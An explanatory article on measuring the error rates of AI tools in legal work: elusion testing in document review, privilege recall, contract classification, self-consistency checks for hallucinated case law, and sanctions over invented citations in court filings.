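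To check whether a review met its target, the team can use an elusion test, which involves drawing a random sample of the documents the team plans neither to read nor to hand over. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate, and the team can use it to estimate recall as it would with an audit of unflagged answers. ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, explains in *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* that the test is appealing because, when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to contain enough of them.

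A low elusion rate doesn't by itself show good recall. Suppose 600 of 100,000 documents are relevant. If a team discarded everything, its elusion rate would be only 0.6 percent, but its recall would be zero. If it instead found 450 of the 600 and discarded 99,000 documents, its elusion rate would be 0.15 percent and its recall 75 percent. *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, from the software company Relativity, recommends sampling all documents, partly because the overall share of relevant documents helps users interpret the elusion rate. It adds that government regulators often ask for the recall estimate. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewers may be biased if they know every document in the sample came from the discard pile.

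### A language model against older software

A 2026 case study by the law firm Redgrave seemed to show that a language model finds far more relevant documents than older software. The firm compared two Relativity products on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. An expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, the language model had a recall of 87.7 percent and a precision of 28.6 percent, while the older software had a recall of 64.4 percent and a precision of 39.2 percent.

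In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and found that these figures came from different tasks. In the older process, a document counted only if contract lawyers had also marked it relevant, while the generative tool's selections counted without that check. The table shows recall when both products do the same task.

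| | Generative tool | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Software's selection alone | 88% | 97% |
| Contract lawyers must also agree | 59.5% | 64% |

The headline comparison was between the top left figure and the bottom right one. The older software's 97 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the software had selected about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the generative tool was comparable to the older software but not superior. They recommend methods they developed themselves, so they aren't neutral judges of the alternatives. The figures above, however, come from Redgrave's own coding.

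Requiring the lawyers' agreement lowered the generative tool's recall by more than 28 points, because the lawyers rejected many documents that the expert considered relevant. This doesn't show that the lawyers were careless, since pairs of professional reviewers in earlier studies agreed on only 16 to 35 percent of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. Even when the same expert coded documents twice, the two sets of relevant documents overlapped by 60 to 81 percent. A disagreement detector's measured performance would therefore depend heavily on whose coding supplied the labels.

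The type of error matters too. Based on the published rates, the generative tool selected about 224 of the 1,000 sampled documents, including 64 of the 73 relevant ones. It therefore made about 169 mistakes, selecting 160 irrelevant documents and missing 9 relevant ones. A detector could flag 70 percent of those mistakes without finding any of the 9 missed documents. If the team searched only the 776 rejected documents, the detector in the running example would flag about 160 of them to find 6 of the missed ones, a precision of 4 percent.

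False alarm rates can also vary greatly between cases. The generative tool selected about 17 percent of the irrelevant documents in the opioid sample. In a 2009 benchmark with 569,034 emails, relevant documents were rarer, at 0.3 to 1.5 percent, yet Cormack and Grossman report a precision of 67 to 88 percent. Those figures imply that fewer than 1 percent of the irrelevant emails were selected. A firm therefore can't use another case's false alarm rate in the precision formula. The comparison doesn't rank the technologies, because the systems and requests were different.

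Resampling might at least offer a finer choice of thresholds. The generative tool had only two usable settings, strict and liberal, and Cormack and Grossman found no principled way to choose between them. Coding each document ten times would allow up to eleven levels of agreement, but it is unclear whether those levels would rank documents usefully.

### Why privilege needs a higher recall

Privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, so a firm has to remove privileged documents from the relevant ones before handing them over. If the firm misses a relevant document in the earlier search, the opposing side lacks a piece of evidence that other documents may supply. Missing a privileged document may let the opposing side read the client's legal advice, and the lawyers who read it will still know what it said even if a judge orders its return.

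Suppose 300 of 10,000 documents due for disclosure are privileged. A recall of 80 percent, which the parties might accept for relevance, would send 60 privileged documents to the opponent. To send no more than 3, the review would need a recall of 99 percent. The cost rule also implies a stricter standard for privilege than for relevance. If missing a relevant document costs as much as 20 reviews, a reliable reviewer should check any document with more than a 5 percent chance of being relevant. If disclosing a privileged document costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the cutoff for privilege is 0.1 percent.

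The usual audit is also too small for privilege review. If a random sample of 300 documents contained no privileged ones, nearly 1 percent of the disclosure, or about 100 documents, could still be privileged. A firm could withhold every doubtful document, but that would deprive the opponent of evidence to which it may be entitled. The search for this section found measurements of relevance but none of recall for privilege, so no published figure supports the claim that a detector makes privilege review safe.

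### Contracts and court judgments

Contract review resembles document sorting because a reviewer can check each answer against the text. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten open models on 123 confidentiality agreements. For each of 17 statements, the models decided whether the agreement supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The best model in the main comparison was right 81.2 percent of the time, so about 19 of every 100 answers sent to a review queue would be wrong.

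Token probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Only the two smallest Gemma models gave significantly lower probabilities to wrong answers across all three labels and all three runs. The most accurate model showed no reliable difference between right and wrong answers for any label. The models wrote an explanation or reasoning before the label, which may have given the label a high probability whether or not that text was sound.

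Baratov and colleagues ran every question three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed between runs. Individual answers could still have varied, since a model can be wrong on 19 percent of questions in each run but on different questions each time. Counting how often the three labels differed would give a crude disagreement score, but they didn't test one.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies calibration and risk control to public collections of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Researchers can use stored judgments to test whether a threshold meets its target, but not to learn how lawyers would handle the flagged cases.

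### Contradictions between repeated answers

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of legal errors by language models, used resampling to measure them. It tested four models from 2023 on thousands of American federal cases. On questions with known answers, such as who wrote an opinion, the error rate ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. These rates are out of date because the models had no legal database to consult and newer ones have replaced them.

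Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for five harder tasks, such as stating a case's central holding. They asked each question twice at temperature 1 and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Since contradictory answers can't both be true, they treated the share of contradictory pairs as a lower bound on the hallucination rate. For central holdings, they put that bound at 63 percent or more.

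The bound is too high if the hallucination rate means the share of answers that are wrong. A contradiction shows only that at least one answer in the pair is wrong. Suppose a model states the correct holding half of the time and otherwise invents a new one. Both answers are correct in a quarter of pairs, so 75 percent of pairs contain a contradiction although only 50 percent of answers are wrong. If the two answers are independent draws and π is the error rate, the share of contradictory pairs is at most:

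$$1-(1-\pi)^2$$

A contradiction rate of 63 percent therefore implies an error rate of at least 39 percent. That is still far too high for legal work, but weaker than the published result.

The method also misses repeated errors, as Dahl and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation had ended there, though many such cases return to a lower court. Because these replies didn't conflict, GPT-4's measured error rate on this task was among the lowest in the study.

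In an appendix, Dahl and colleagues come closer to testing a detector. For questions with known answers, they drew ten samples at temperature 1 and measured how often the samples agreed. GPT-4's agreement differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and the models were consistently overconfident. Rescaling the scores reduced GPT-4's gap to about 3 points. But a small gap doesn't show that a score can separate wrong answers from correct ones. Llama 2's gap also fell to under 4 points, because rescaling gave all of its answers low confidence. Dahl and colleagues don't report recall or a false alarm rate at any threshold, but they released the raw responses, so other researchers may be able to calculate both for these older models.

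### Real cases with the wrong holding

Commercial legal research tools search a database and give the model the passages they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Hallucination rates ranged from 17 to 33 percent. The tests ran from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its product, so the figures don't describe today's tools.

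Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. Another of its answers described Nebraska's highest court as reversing the United States Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. A Lexis answer described a Missouri law as valid and cited the decision that had struck it down.

Resampling may miss a mistake caused by a misleading passage if the search returns that passage each time. Repeating the search as well as the answer could help, but only if the new searches returned better sources. Magesh and colleagues rejected self-checking for grading the answers in their study and used people with legal expertise instead. Their choice of graders doesn't show how well disagreement between sampled answers finds errors.

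With the recall and false alarm rate of the running example, precision would be 42 percent at an error rate of 17 percent and 63 percent at an error rate of 33 percent. Reviewers would find many errors in the queue, but 7 to 16 percent of the answers released without review would still be wrong, so a lawyer couldn't safely file those answers without reading them.

### Invented citations in court

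Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material from an AI system. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. The software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) put it at 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations escaped notice.

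Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in such filings. Invented citations made up 53 percent, misdescribed real cases 26 percent and false quotations 20 percent. Invented citations are probably overrepresented, since an opponent can expose one with a single search.

The client may suffer for the lawyer's mistake. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

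The court relied on an earlier ruling that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they cite. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities exist and citations are accurate. Because of these duties, a person has to check every citation in a court filing whatever its disagreement score, so a detector can only help reviewers decide which ones to check first or most carefully. In a hospital, by contrast, a low score might justify releasing an answer without review.

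### Resampling or looking up the case

Resampling can expose an invented case when the model has no stable details to repeat. The model may give different answers when asked several times for the case's judge, facts and outcome. Asking again for a supporting case is less useful, because the model could name different real cases that support the same point.

The questions also have to ask for something the citation doesn't reveal. The *U.S. Reports* contain only Supreme Court decisions, so a model can infer the court from an invented citation to that series. Every sample would then agree, even though the case doesn't exist.

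Asking whether a case is real has a similar weakness, because a model strongly inclined to answer yes, or to answer no, can give the same answer in every sample even when it has no information about the case. Dahl and colleagues gave the models invented cases with plausible names and citations. GPT-3.5 accepted 66 percent of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97 percent of those from district courts. GPT-4 accepted almost none from the Supreme Court and 7 percent from district courts, but it also tended to answer that real cases did not exist.

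A database lookup answers the question of existence directly. The table compares what each check could be expected to find.

| Error | Resampling | Database lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Finds it if the details vary | Finds it if the database is complete |
| False quotation | Finds it if the wording varies | Finds it by searching the opinion |
| Real case, wrong holding | Finds it if the model's reading varies | Confirms only that the case exists |
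| Overruled case cited as valid | Finds it if the answers conflict | Finds it if the database records later decisions |

Looking up citations can also miss errors. Asked about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Lexis's tool cited a real opinion by another judge. Confirming that the citation existed wouldn't have caught the error, but comparing the judges' names would have. In another answer, the tool cited a case that was still valid but relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. Checking the status of the cited case wouldn't have revealed the problem.

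A firm should therefore look up every citation and quotation before resampling. Disagreement among the resampled answers might then help lawyers decide which descriptions of real cases to read most closely, because confirming that a case and its quotations are real doesn't show that the case is described correctly.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have tested a self-consistency detector in a working legal queue for disclosure, privilege, contracts or research. For research and drafting, a useful test would begin with statements from real drafts that had already passed a citation lookup. Lawyers would read each cited case, without seeing the disagreement scores, and decide whether it supported the statement. The researchers would set a review load that a firm could handle and report the detector's recall, its false alarm rate and the share of errors with a disagreement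 score of zero. They should also measure how many flagged errors the firm's own reviewers corrected and how long the checks took.

A usable estimate of recall needs about 80 wrong answers. If errors were as common as in the commercial tools of 2024, lawyers would have to check roughly 240 to 470 statements to find that many. Privilege review would take far more work. In the earlier example, about 0.6 percent of the documents cleared for disclosure were privileged, so experts would have to read more than 13,000 cleared documents to find 80 that the model had missed.
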